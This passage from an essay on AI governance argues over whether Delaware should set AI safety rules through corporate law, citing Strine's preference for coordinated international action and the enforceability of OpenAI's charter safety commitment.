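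This reply refutes the claim that Delaware is neutral when it leaves its law alone, but it doesn't show that Delaware should write safety rules for everyone. Strine himself would rather see the United States, the EU and other rich democracies act together. He points out that dangerous AI is dangerous everywhere, no matter where its maker is chartered. He also worries that small havens will compete for AI companies by offering investors and managers protection from liability. Stricter rules in Delaware could push more companies to those havens.

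The objection is weaker when a state only enforces what a company has promised. OpenAI chose to put its safety rule in a Delaware charter, partly to satisfy two attorneys general, and anyone who relies on that promise benefits if a court can enforce it. Delaware has a good claim to decide whether OpenAI's directors kept their word, but a much weaker one to decide how much risk of a biological attack people in India should accept in return for better medicines.
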